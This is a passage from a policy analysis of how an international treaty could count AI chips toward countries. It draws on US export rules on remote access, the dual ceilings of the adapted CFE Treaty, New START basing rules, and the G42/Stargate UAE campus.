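BIS acted on part of this argument in November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing time, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this demand to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among importers of AI chips.

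The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. It is binding while BIS collects comments, and the comment period ends on 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. A passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) specifically mentions companies that use American chips to train advanced models.

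Under the rule's main provision, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. BIS now applies the parent test to these customers as well as to buyers. With the rounded H100 score of 16,000, the threshold is

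12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

The more exact score of 15,824 gives about 758 H100s. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed the threshold, and National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would do so. At full rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level.

The diffusion rule instead assigned its default allocation of 790 million TPP to the country where the chips went (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Under the new rule, the license requirement depends on the end customer, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) emphasizes.

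A provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 600 H100s at each of two linked sites, its access totals about 19 million TPP. If the sites weren't linked, it would have about 9.5 million at each, below the threshold. The rule therefore limits concentrations of computing power but not the total amount Chinese companies can rent.

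The text also doesn't clearly settle whether BIS would add up the access of separate customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 500 H100s each would stay under the threshold separately but exceed it together. A treaty with national totals would have to add the two companies' access together.

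BIS also counts indirect access. The requirement can apply when the data center's customer is, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to the Chinese company. This definition of use is too broad for a treaty, because the same chips could count toward both Singapore and China.

If a data center starts giving Chinese companies more access than is permitted to chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips have not moved. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad.

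Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to the covered companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that filing an application by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman writes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that it would be reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

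The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social media feeds do. The data center must provide the covered access only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The exemption would be risky in a treaty because a customer could rent chips to rank videos and then use them to train a language model. Inspectors would have to examine the customer's work to detect this.

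BIS also argues that its 2023 license requirement already covered some rentals. In its reading, which Holland & Knight quote, an exporter supplies chips "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The 50% test gives quite different results from the new threshold:

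| Data center | Chinese company rents | Share | Aggregate TPP | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 100,000 H100s | 2,000 | 2% | 31.6 million | No | Yes |

A percentage is the wrong measure for a cap, since 2% of a large campus can have more computing power than an entire small one.

The United States imposed this rule alone, and its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. A treaty would need to count the computing power a Chinese company rents in Virginia as well as in Malaysia.

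### Turning rentals into national totals

BIS only needs to know whether a data center has crossed a threshold. A treaty body would need to assign every covered chip to a country for every hour of the year. TPP measures speed, so it doesn't show whether a customer had the chips for an hour or a month. The records would have to multiply chips by hours. For each rental, the amount added to the customer's country would be

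H100-equivalents rented × hours rented / hours in the period

Averaging a country's rented computing power over time gives a number of H100-equivalents that the treaty body can compare directly with a stockpile cap. Every rented hour should count at the chip's full rated speed, because measuring the work actually done would require providers to monitor what their customers run, and customers would have a reason to make that work look smaller.

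Providers already know from billing how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They may not know who ultimately owns the customer or whether it resells the time, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. The American rule gives them a reason to find out, because exporters must obtain evidence of a data center's customer checks, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS also required recipients to screen remote users in a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register.

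China would be unlikely to accept an American provider's word for how much Chinese companies had rented. The treaty could require both the provider and the customer to report each rental, so the treaty body could compare the two records and investigate any difference.

A long averaging period allows bursts of computing. With a one-year average and a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, a country's companies could use 40 million for three months and none for the other nine. They would do no more computing in total, but they could finish a large training run in a quarter of the time. A daily average would prevent this, but it could put a country in breach because one job overran. A monthly average with a separate daily ceiling, perhaps 20% above the cap, would be a reasonable compromise.

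Chips that nobody has rented also need to be assigned to a country, or a provider could hold a large reserve that no country's total includes. They should probably count toward the home country of the firm that controls them, because that firm decides who gets them next and can use them itself in the meantime. Chips that a customer has reserved but left unused should count toward the customer's country, because the customer has paid for exclusive access to them.

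### One cluster, three customers, one month

Suppose an American company owns a campus in Norway with 100,000 H100s. Over a 30-day month (720 hours), it has 72 million chip-hours to sell. The company rents some of the chips to firms from Japan, France and India, and the rest stand idle.

| User | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Counted toward the user's country |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Japanese company | 60,000 | 1–20 | 28.8 million | 40,000 |
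| French company | 30,000 | 1–30 | 21.6 million | 30,000 |
| Indian company | 50,000 | 21–26 | 7.2 million | 10,000 |
| Idle (United States) | varies | varies | 14.4 million | 20,000 |
| Total | | | 72.0 million | 100,000 |

For example, India's figure is 50,000 chips × 144 hours / 720 hours = 10,000. Norway's total doesn't change. A host-state rule would count all 100,000 chips toward Norway, and a parent rule would count them all toward the United States.

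An inspector would find Japan using 60,000 chips and India none on day 10, but India using 50,000 and Japan none on day 25. Neither visit would give the right monthly figures, so inspections would have to check the records rather than replace them.

The provider has to account for all 72 million hours, so it can't leave any out without creating a gap, though it could still assign them to the wrong country. If it reported the Indian rental as idle time, 10,000 hours would move from India's total to the American total, which would give Washington a reason to object. The electricity meter would provide another check, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

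### Hidden customers, confidentiality and eviction

Because usage changes daily, a government might not learn that its companies had exceeded the cap until the month was over. It could require companies to get a permit before renting more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents anywhere in the world. Most companies never rent that many and would not need one. A company could still hide a foreign rental by not applying, and its government would then depend on the provider's report to detect it.

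Intermediaries are harder to deal with. A Chinese developer could rent through a Singaporean reseller, and the provider's records would list only the reseller. If a data center won't or can't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. A treaty could similarly count rented chips toward the reseller's home state until the reseller proved who used them. In the Norwegian example, if the Japanese company resold half its time to a French one, Japan's count would fall to 20,000 and France's would rise to 50,000, so Japan would want the resale recorded. But the treaty's presumption wouldn't work if the reseller's government had plenty of unused allowance and was willing to lend it.

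A developer could also spread its rentals over a hundred small accounts. That would be awkward for training a large model, which usually needs thousands of chips working closely together, but would work much better for running a finished model.

Providers also promise their customers confidentiality, and the size of a rental can show competitors how large a model a company is training. The count requires names, owners, quantities and times, but not the customer's data or code. Providers could submit records under coded names and reveal a random sample to inspectors, and the treaty body could publish only national totals. Military customers would probably reject even this. Their own government could declare those rentals as a single figure, although outsiders couldn't check it properly.

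The strongest objection is that a user's access depends on someone else's permission. A host can cut the power, and an owner can end the contract. Governments can also interfere quickly. Under the American rule, data centers in other countries may have to stop serving large Chinese customers if they don't have licenses by February 2027. China could reasonably complain about using up its allowance on chips that Washington can take away. But under the user rule, the chips stop counting toward China when the service stops. China would then have room under its cap for other chips, though that would help little if it couldn't buy them.

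Counting computing power toward its user is also too lenient toward owners, because they can end their customers' rentals. Suppose American companies own 14 million H100-equivalents, use 9 million and rent 5 million to foreign customers. The American total is 9 million, under a cap of 10 million. If the companies ended the foreign contracts and took the chips back, they would have 14 million, and a monthly average might take weeks to show the breach. A treaty could give other countries time to react by requiring six months' notice before a provider ended a large foreign rental, but a government preparing to break the cap could order the provider to ignore the notice period.

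## The case for two ceilings, or for banning chips held abroad

If a cap depends on one link between a chip and a country, companies can get around it by changing only that link. Under a host-state rule they can build abroad, and under a parent rule they can sell their chips and lease them back. A treaty could make this harder by counting every chip under two links, each with its own ceiling. It could also ban arrangements that link a chip to different countries. No government appears to have proposed either design for chips, but arms treaties contain versions of both.

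### National and territorial ceilings for tanks

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal totals, including 20,000 tanks each. The Warsaw Pact broke up in 1991, and three of its former members later joined NATO. These three still had to coordinate their weapons levels with Russia to stay within the eastern limit (Boese, *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*). In November 1999 thirty governments signed an agreement to replace the bloc totals, which the White House (1999) called obsolete, with limits for each country.

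The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), signed at a meeting hosted by the OSCE, a regional security organization, sets two kinds of ceiling. A national ceiling limits a country's own weapons anywhere in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limits all the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery inside a country's borders, including those of foreign forces. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling, but it would not have affected how many tanks Germany itself could own.

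| Tanks | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 1,812 | None |
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 |

The United States had no territorial ceiling because it has no territory in the treaty area. Luxembourg could own no tanks but could host 143. About twenty countries, including Poland, set their two ceilings at the same level, so they could host foreign forces permanently only by keeping fewer weapons of their own at home. With 100 American tanks on its territory, Poland could have kept at most 1,630 of its own there. Boese explains that this assured Moscow that NATO's expansion would not increase the number of weapons in the new member states.

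Several of the detailed rules would work for chips. A host country generally had to consent explicitly before foreign weapons arrived. Weapons still in production or awaiting export counted under neither ceiling, and Taiwan would want the same exemption for finished chips waiting to leave its factories. A country could temporarily exceed its territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks for exercises or short deployments. A chip treaty could allow a similar excess while a data center runs old and new chips side by side during an upgrade.

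NATO refused to accept territorial ceilings for aircraft and helicopters because it thought nobody could verify such limits on weapons that move so easily. Chips in racks are more like tanks, which are harder to move, but rented computing time is more like aircraft.

### Why the adapted treaty never took effect

The agreement could enter into force only after all thirty signatories ratified it. At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its weapons from Moldova and reduce those in Georgia. Graef writes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that NATO members refused to ratify the agreement until Russia kept these promises. Russia reduced its munitions in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the conflicts over the two countries' breakaway regions left the matter unresolved.

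Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the agreement. Ukraine never deposited its ratification, so the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists only the other three. When Russia deposited its ratification in December 2004, the Russian parliament accused NATO members of inventing pretexts for delay. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007 and left it in November 2023. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty.

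The governments therefore disagreed about Russian troops, not the counting rules. That is somewhat encouraging for double ceilings, but no government ever had to comply with them. NATO members could also sign without destroying any weapons, because they held 64,091 and their national ceilings added up to 79,967. A cap on chips would be harder to agree on if it required large companies to stop buying.

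The Russian parliament also complained about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which were outside the treaty and could host NATO forces. Both ceilings covered only weapons on the parties' European territory, so an American tank in Estonia would have counted toward neither. A chip treaty could avoid this by applying its national ceiling worldwide. American-owned chips would then count toward the American ceiling even in countries that had not joined.

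### Duties that follow from either link

Other treaties make two governments responsible for the same object without setting ceilings. States without nuclear weapons that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear activities. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* applies this duty to a state's activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere," and any one of these links is enough. If one of these states ran a reactor in another, its own agreement would cover the reactor because of its control, and the host's agreement would cover it because of its location.

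The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar wording. Each member must destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, any in a place under its jurisdiction or control, and any it abandoned on another member's territory. Japan has spent years destroying shells that its army left in China during the Second World War.

Overlapping duties to destroy a shell work well because destroying it once satisfies everyone. A chip, however, counts toward a total for as long as it exists. If a treaty gave each country a single cap on the chips "under its jurisdiction or control", an American-owned campus in Britain would count toward both countries' totals. The totals would add up to more chips than exist, and Britain and the United States would each have a fair complaint. Two separate ceilings would keep both governments responsible while counting each chip only once under each kind of ceiling.

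### Two sets of figures for the same loans

International bank lending raises a similar difficulty, since the office that makes a loan can be in one country and its parent bank in another. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, therefore publishes two sets of statistics. The locational statistics assign a loan to the country of the lending office, while the consolidated statistics assign it to the country where the parent bank has its headquarters.

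Suppose the London branch of a Japanese bank lends $100 million to a company in Brazil. The locational statistics record a claim on Brazil by banks in Britain, and the consolidated statistics record a claim on Brazil by Japanese banks. An economist studying London as a financial center would use the first, while a Japanese regulator worried about a default would use the second.

The two sets can have different totals. If the bank's Tokyo office provided the $100 million to the branch, the locational statistics include both that transfer and the loan to Brazil, so they show $200 million of cross-border lending. The consolidated statistics leave out transfers within a banking group and show $100 million. For chips, the totals should match, because each chip has one location and, under suitable rules for joint ventures, one controlling country. If the totals differed, inspectors would know somebody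 had made a mistake or left chips out.

The comparison is limited because banks report to their own central banks, and the statistics do not determine how much any country may lend. Under a chip treaty, both sets of figures would determine whether a country was in breach, so governments would have more reason to distort them.

### The four-state campus under two ceilings

The earlier hypothetical campus had 100,000 H100s in state H, owned through a subsidiary in O by a parent in P, with 80,000 of them rented to a company from U. Each state also had 50,000 chips at home. A treaty could base its national ceiling on the parent's home, which is close to the adapted CFE Treaty's requirement that a state account for and control the weapons under its ceiling. The counts would then be:

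| | H | O | P | U | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| National count | 50,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Territorial count | 150,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |

If every ceiling is 120,000, H exceeds its territorial ceiling and P exceeds its national one. Changing only the chips' owner or only their location would bring just one of the two countries into compliance. If the parent sold 30,000 chips to a company from U but left them in place, P would be down to 120,000 but H would still have 150,000. If the parent shipped the 30,000 home instead, H would comply but P would not. Selling them to a company from U and also shipping them there would fix both, but then U really would have gained the chips and P really would have lost them, which is the best argument for two ceilings.

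The two ceilings still don't count chips toward the country whose companies rent them. U has 50,000 chips in both rows, although its companies use 130,000. A treaty could add a third ceiling for use, which U would exceed. That ceiling would require rental records as well as the other data.

The adapted CFE Treaty required each government to report its own weapons and any foreign weapons it allowed on its territory, so the host and the owner would each have reported the same tanks. A chip treaty could require H to report the serial numbers of chips in its buildings, and P to report those of chips its companies held. If H listed 100,000 and P listed 80,000, inspectors would know which 20,000 to ask about.

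This is less work than it sounds, since one register with columns for location and parent company would produce both counts. But parent companies are hard to trace, so the second column is hard to fill in. Two ceilings can also weaken the cross-check they make possible. Under a host-state rule, P's government has no reason to hide the campus. With two ceilings, H and P are both over their limits, and both would benefit from leaving the same 30,000 chips off the register. Their reports would agree, so only an inspector from elsewhere could discover the omission.

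### Hosts with room they cannot use

Double ceilings also leave some allowances unused. In the earlier example of a host-state rule, American companies filled their own country's cap of 10 million H100-equivalents and the caps of ten other countries, at 1 million each. A second ceiling of the same size, on the chips each country's companies own anywhere, would stop American companies at 10 million in total. If companies from the other ten countries could afford only 2 million, the eleven countries would hold at most 12 million of the 20 million chips allowed, leaving 8 million unused.

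A government that wants to slow AI development may see this as an advantage, but a host country that wants a campus and has no companies able to build one will not. It would have land, power and room under its territorial ceiling, but no American company would have enough allowance left to build there.

Some hosts, by contrast, would have too little room for their own companies' chips. If H's companies wanted to fill its national ceiling of 120,000 at home, the foreign campus would leave them room for only 20,000. The CFE negotiators dealt with this by giving Germany and other traditional hosts of foreign forces territorial ceilings above their national ones. For chips, governments would have to decide which countries deserved the extra room, and countries that hoped to attract campuses would all ask for it.

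Countries could also transfer allowances. Under the adapted CFE Treaty, one country could raise a ceiling if another lowered the same kind of ceiling by the same amount. Unless every member agreed to more, a country could raise its tank ceiling in any five-year period by no more than 40 tanks or 20%, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 150 tanks. Limits on transfers would matter for chips too. If the ten smaller countries could sell all of their unused national allowances, American companies could buy allowances for 8 million chips and reach a total of 18 million.

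### New START's rule on basing

Under New START, which took a simpler approach, neither the United States nor Russia could base strategic arms covered by the treaty outside its own territory. Another article restricted transfers to third parties. The host and owner of these weapons were therefore always the same country.

The rule depended on the meaning of "basing" a weapon. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that a base was a permanent facility supporting a weapon's routine, long-term operation. Heavy bombers could still visit other countries if their government notified the other party, and submarines could call at foreign ports. The treaty's database would show a visiting bomber as based at its home airfield but located at the one it was visiting.

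By 2010 neither country permanently based such weapons abroad, so the ban required little of them. It also did not cover the shorter-range American aircraft in Europe that Moscow had complained about since SALT. The ban lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. Liang reports that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally.

### Banning chips held abroad

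An equivalent rule for chips would bar companies from owning or controlling AI chips outside their home country. A data center would count as a base because it supports the chips' routine operation. Governments could exempt chips that are only temporarily abroad, such as those in transit or at a trade fair.

In the four-state example, the parent would have to sell the 100,000 chips to a company in H or take them home. Either way, the subsidiary in O would no longer own any. If the parent sold them all, H would have 150,000 under every rule except one based on use. If it took them all home, P would have 150,000. With a cap of 120,000, it would have to split them, for example by selling 50,000 and taking 50,000 home, which would leave H and P with 100,000 each.

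A ban would be easier to enforce than a cap in one respect. A single American-controlled cluster in Malaysia would be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not need to add up the American total. They would still need to know that the cluster was American-controlled, so the ban would need the same definition of control as a parent rule. Companies would also have an even stronger reason to hide who controlled them.

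A ban on chips held abroad would also need a rule for rentals. If U's company could still rent chips from the new owner in H, it would keep using chips abroad. If the treaty banned such rentals too, developers without enough chips at home would lose access to the international cloud market.

A ban would cost much more for chips than it did for nuclear weapons. Going by the 775-project review, it would affect American-run sites abroad with about 22% of the world's data center capacity. Companies could ship the chips home, but not the buildings or the grid connections, and the American grid might not have enough spare capacity to power the returning chips. Forced sales would also favor buyers, because everyone would know the owners had to sell.

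A long transition would reduce these losses. New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits, and many AI chips wear out or become uneconomic sooner than that. Companies could keep the chips they already had abroad and not replace them. They would lose later earnings from their buildings, but local companies could buy the buildings and install their own chips.

Those local companies would need money and a supplier, and many countries have neither. A ban would leave those countries with only the chips their own companies or governments could buy. Some could still rent computing power from abroad, if the treaty allowed it, but their hospitals and government agencies would depend on machines subject to another country's courts. That would be worse than foreign ownership for a country that accepted a foreign campus partly to keep its data at home.

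## Gulf campuses under each rule

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the money, land and energy to host large AI data centers, but it depends on American companies for the chips. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. American companies, an Emirati company and the Emirati government could all own chips there, so the attribution rules would give very different totals for the same campus.

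### Who builds, owns and uses the campus

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads a consortium with American partners that will build and invest in the campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, whose investors include Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm.

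The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The partners said when they announced it that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

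The partners do not appear to have published who will own the chips or how they will split the cost. If Oracle buys chips and installs them in G42's building, an arrangement called colocation, the owner is American. If G42 buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, the owner is Emirati and the user is American. G42 will probably own at least some of them. At a hearing, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described American oversight of clusters "used and owned by G42", according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

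The users will also come from several countries. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

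The campus was still mostly a plan in late 2026. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this phase as almost finished, and on 26 October EconoTimes reported that it was still expected to start. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

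### From 500,000 chips a year to 35,000

Press reports in 2025 said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. A report published on MEXC gives the same annual figure for 2025 to 2027. G42's share would be 100,000 a year, the number it had sought in earlier talks, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

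The United States approved far fewer at first. In October 2025 the Trump administration reportedly left G42 out of its first deal to export Nvidia chips to the UAE. A spokesperson responded that G42 could safely house and own the chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived by July 2026.

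Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or about 350 chips per megawatt. The same ratio gives rough sizes for the rest of the project:

| | Chips | Power |
|---|---:|---:|
| G42's license of November 2025 | 35,000 | 0.1 GW |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 70,000 | 0.2 GW |
| All of Stargate UAE | 350,000 | 1 GW |
| Reported import limit, 2025–2027 | 1,500,000 | 4.3 GW |
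| Whole campus | 1,750,000 | 5 GW |

The reported import limit therefore fits the size of the campus, but the license covered only half of the first phase. If each chip scored 36,000 TPP, like an Nvidia B200, the whole campus would hold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the estimated world stock in January 2026. Stargate UAE alone would hold almost 800,000, which under a host-state rule would use up most of a 1 million cap like the one smaller countries had in the earlier example.

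### The American rule of July 2026

BIS then removed the UAE from two groups of countries that it restricts over missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, which includes close American allies. The changes took effect on 10 July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Advanced chips going to the UAE still need a license unless the final recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities.

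| Approved entities | License-free goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Advanced chips and many other controlled goods | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Advanced chips and many other controlled goods | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud division | Advanced chips | 6 April 2027 |

The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees, so a state oil company would still need a license or an approval of its own. BIS also said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

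The list sets no limit on the number of chips, so any limit of 100,000 a year on G42, or 500,000 on the whole country, would have to come from somewhere else. Just Security concludes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips, though it expresses doubt that G42 has the staff and capacity to match the large American cloud companies.

BIS approved the American companies on the list together with all their subsidiaries, which is close to a parent test, but for the Emirati companies it named particular legal entities. The buyer doesn't have to be on the list, so a bank could buy chips and lease them to G42. The approval then depends on who receives and uses the chips, while an owner rule would count them toward the bank's country.

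Just Security also warned that the rule removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers, because BIS had imposed those limits through the licenses. The November rule on remote access has since restored a limit for larger rentals.

### What "become U.S. companies" could mean

In its explanation of the July rule, BIS wrote that if the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. That phrase is not in the regulation itself, where a note provides only that their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, treats becoming American as a condition of the approval but gives the date as 10 April.

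BIS did not define "U.S. company." Export control experts told EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter covering the Middle East, that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. G42 might have to incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or put its most sensitive work under a separate American-controlled board.

Washington's purpose is also unclear. EnterpriseAM gives three possible explanations for the deadline. It could let the United States withdraw the approval if chips or technology reach China, give it leverage to obtain Emirati investment, or be a first step toward an American stake in G42, like the one the administration took in Intel. BIS did not answer the newsletter's questions, so these are outsiders' guesses.

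People familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had said G42 planned to become an American company owned mostly by American investors (*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, carried by Hindustan Times). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, according to EnterpriseAM. G42 has said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all requirements.

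June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM in late October that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep G42's approval than to restructure the company for it. G42 has a commercial reason to stay Emirati. It sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computing power while keeping legal and political control over their work. That promise would be hard to keep if G42 became an American company, because it would then fall under the American law that can require companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

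### The American and Emirati totals

The actual division of the chips is unknown, so this example uses invented figures based on the reported import limit. American companies own 400,000 chips on the campus, G42 owns 100,000, and Emirati government agencies own 50,000. The 550,000 chips would need about 1.6 gigawatts.

The user rule needs more assumptions. The American companies use 300,000 of their chips themselves, and rent 60,000 to Emirati companies and 40,000 to companies from other countries. G42 uses 40,000 itself, and rents 50,000 to an American developer and 10,000 to companies from other countries. The agencies use all of theirs.

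| Attribution rule | American companies' 400,000 | G42's 100,000 | Agencies' 50,000 | US total | UAE total |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Host state | UAE | UAE | UAE | 0 | 550,000 |
| Owner, if the American companies hold title directly | US | UAE | UAE | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Owner, if they hold title through Emirati subsidiaries | UAE | UAE | UAE | 0 | 550,000 |
| Parent | US | UAE | UAE | 400,000 | 150,000 |
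| User | Split | Split | UAE | 350,000 | 150,000 |

Under the user rule, another 50,000 chips count toward other countries.

Under the owner rule, the American companies could shift 400,000 chips between the two totals by choosing which subsidiary signs the purchase order. American export rules would not prevent this, because BIS approved their subsidiaries in the UAE as well.

The user rule favors the UAE in a less obvious way, because OpenAI's chips would count toward the United States even when they ran chatbots for Emirati ministries. The UAE could therefore run much of its government on AI without adding to its own total. If an Emirati agency instead rented the chips and ran an open model on them, they would count toward the UAE, although officials might notice little difference.

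### Moving 100,000 chips by changing G42's nationality

If G42 became American in a way that satisfied the parent rule, its 100,000 chips would count toward the American total instead of the Emirati one. The United States would then have 500,000 chips on the campus and the UAE 50,000. Under the user rule, the 40,000 chips that G42 uses itself would also shift to the American total, giving the United States 390,000 and the UAE 110,000. The host-state totals would not change, because the chips would stay where they are.

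Whether G42 would become American under an attribution rule depends on what the company changed. In each case below, the current Emirati company keeps title to the chips unless the table lists a new owner.

| Change to G42 | Owner rule | Parent rule |
|---|---|---|
| American investors buy most of the shares, but none gains control and the headquarters stays in Abu Dhabi | UAE | UAE |
| An American company buys a controlling stake | UAE | US |
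| The headquarters moves to the United States, but Sheikh Tahnoun keeps control | UAE | US, unless the treaty looks beyond the headquarters |
| A new Delaware subsidiary takes title to the chips, and nothing else changes | US | UAE |

The plan that the Wall Street Journal's sources described, for American investors to own most of G42, might therefore not change either total. BIS could accept G42 as an American company while a treaty body still counted its chips toward the UAE. For this reason, a treaty should not borrow the phrase "U.S. company" from the July rule.

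The change could also affect how chips in the United States are counted. Core42 is expanding a site in New York to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis. The two sites could hold about 28,000 similar chips. A host-state rule would always count these toward the United States, while a parent rule would count them toward the UAE until G42 became American. Under the parent rule, a full conversion would shift 128,000 chips in total from the UAE's count to the American one.

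This would be a problem for a United States already at its cap. Washington might want control of G42 to keep the company's chips away from China, but the 128,000 chips, scored as B200s, would put the United States over its cap by about 290,000 H100-equivalents. The UAE would then have room for a new Emirati company to buy the same number. A treaty could count a company toward its new country only once that country had room, and bar the old country from reusing the allowance in the meantime. The companies would then have to wait for the treaty body before closing a sale.

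Under a ban on chips held abroad, G42's chips in Abu Dhabi would comply while G42 was Emirati and violate the ban as soon as it became American. G42 would then have to sell the chips or ship them to the United States, which would defeat the purpose of becoming American to get more.

### Humain and data embassies

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, is easier to assign to a country. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs it, so its chips in Saudi Arabia count toward Saudi Arabia under the host, owner and parent rules. The United States approved 35,000 chips for Humain at the same time as it approved chips for G42. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, and it still intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026).

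Saudi Arabia did not get the status the UAE received in July. Washington can revoke Humain's license for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that the license "may be ephemeral." She thinks the UAE's closer defense ties and the American export control officer stationed there help explain the difference. The UAE also joined the war against Iran on the American side.

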